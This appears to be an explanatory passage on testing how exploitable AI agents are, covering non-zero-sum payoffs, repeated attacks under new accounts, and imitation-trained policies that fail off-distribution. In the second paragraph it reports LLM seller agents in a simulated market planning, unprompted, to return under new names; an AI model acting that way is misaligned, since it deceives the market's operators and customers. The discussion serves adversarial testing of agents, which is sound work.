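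When a game is not zero-sum, an opponent's gain need not equal the agent's loss, so a single exploitability figure cannot describe both. In Trust-and-Split, greedy opponents earned 30.0 per round against the Advantage Alignment agents, which earned 26.2. Two of those agents playing each other earned 41.6 each. An opponent who wants a high payoff should therefore cooperate, and a search for the highest payoff will tend to find cooperation. An opponent who only wants to hurt the agent might prefer greed. Testers need to decide which kind of opponent worries them and train exploiters with the matching reward.

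Opponents in deployment often get only a few attempts, which is the best reason to expect them to do worse than a tester. The cyclic adversary played about a million training games against KataGo, while a shop's negotiating agent could block a customer after far fewer attempts. But an attacker can practise on a private copy if the agent uses a public model, and Foster points out that experience with one agent could help against others built on the same model. Attackers can also come back under new names. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language models acting as sellers showed signs of planning to do this in 63.4% of tests, without any instruction to cheat. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts and each account is limited to ten, a customer with one account has a 1% chance of success, and a customer with 500 accounts has a 99% chance.

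A long record without losses in deployment is weaker evidence that an agent is hard to exploit than it seems, because ordinary opponents may never reach the situations in which the agent is weak. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that an agent trained by imitation can copy an equilibrium expert perfectly in every situation that arises in the expert's games and still be highly exploitable, with possible losses that grow in proportion to the length of the game. An opponent only has to steer play into a situation that the expert never encountered. A perfect copy is itself an equilibrium policy if the expert's games cover every possible situation, but no deployment record in a large game comes close to covering them all.
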